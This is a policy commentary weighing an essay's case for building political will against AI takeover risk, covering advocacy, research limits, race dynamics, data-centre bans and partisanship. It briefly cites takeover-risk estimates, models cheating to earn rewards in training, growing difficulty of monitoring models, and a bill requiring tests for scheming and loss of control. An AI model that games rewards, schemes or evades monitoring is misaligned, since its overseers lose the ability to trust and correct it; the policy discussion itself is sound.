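The essay offers weaker support for a change in *public* attitude than its title suggests, because it deals mainly with the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and their advisers. It treats public salience as a separate way to put pressure on them. A single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence, which suggests that a little direct persuasion can have a large effect. The author acknowledges an interest in the conclusion, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

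The opposing case is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, however much they want to. Anthropic calls finding a model's worst tendencies before release "unsettled science". It also expects that monitoring models, and stopping them from cheating to earn rewards in training, will become harder as they advance. SaferAI would give only 59 per cent to a company that adopted every best practice already in use across the industry. *AI 2040* still puts the risk of takeover at between 19 and 30 per cent under its most cooperative plan, which includes years of extra time and a vastly larger research effort. Willingness and money may not be enough, just as four decades of generous funding have not produced an AIDS vaccine.

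The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different systems. For the models of 2026, many known measures remain unused, and political will could put them in place within a few years. For superintelligence, research is the greater limit, and the essay's author accepts that nobody knows how to align such a system reliably. Political will would help there mostly by giving researchers more time, with no guarantee that they would find an answer.

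### How alarm could make things worse

A frightened public could push governments to go faster, as happened after Sputnik, and news of a Chinese lead in AI could easily have the same effect. Richard Ngo, a researcher cited in the same essay, argues that raising awareness without concrete proposals can feed a race, and that some people who heard about the danger responded by founding new laboratories such as OpenAI. The essay responds that campaigners now have specific requests, such as enforcing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Such requests reduce the danger when the audience is a civil servant who can act on them, but they help less with a public that hears mainly that AI will soon be immensely powerful.

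Public alarm could also lead to efforts to stop data centres, as it did in the 2026 midterms, and these could get in the way of a treaty between the United States and China. Such a treaty would depend on inspectors being able to find the relevant computers, and very large data centres are hard to hide. If local bans scattered construction across countries outside the treaty, compliance would be harder to check.

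Acting early also carries a risk. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, worries that governments in a hurry will adopt bad rules and be unable to change them. European policy on GM crops supports his concern, since many national bans stayed in place after the evidence had stopped supporting them. The essay's author answers that if the chance of takeover is close to even, doing nothing is much more dangerous. This reply persuades only people who accept that probability. Rules that expire unless legislators renew them would answer part of Ball's objection, but a later government could let them lapse once the public had lost interest.

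The parties might also take opposite sides. The essay dismisses this worry on the grounds that AI policy is already partisan, but American polls still show only a modest gap between the parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers test frontier systems for scheming and loss of control before release, and would penalise those who refused. Hawley did so while his own party's president was pushing in the other direction. A movement closely identified with the Democrats would make such cooperation politically riskier for Republicans, and could leave safety laws as vulnerable to the next election as the 2022 climate law was.
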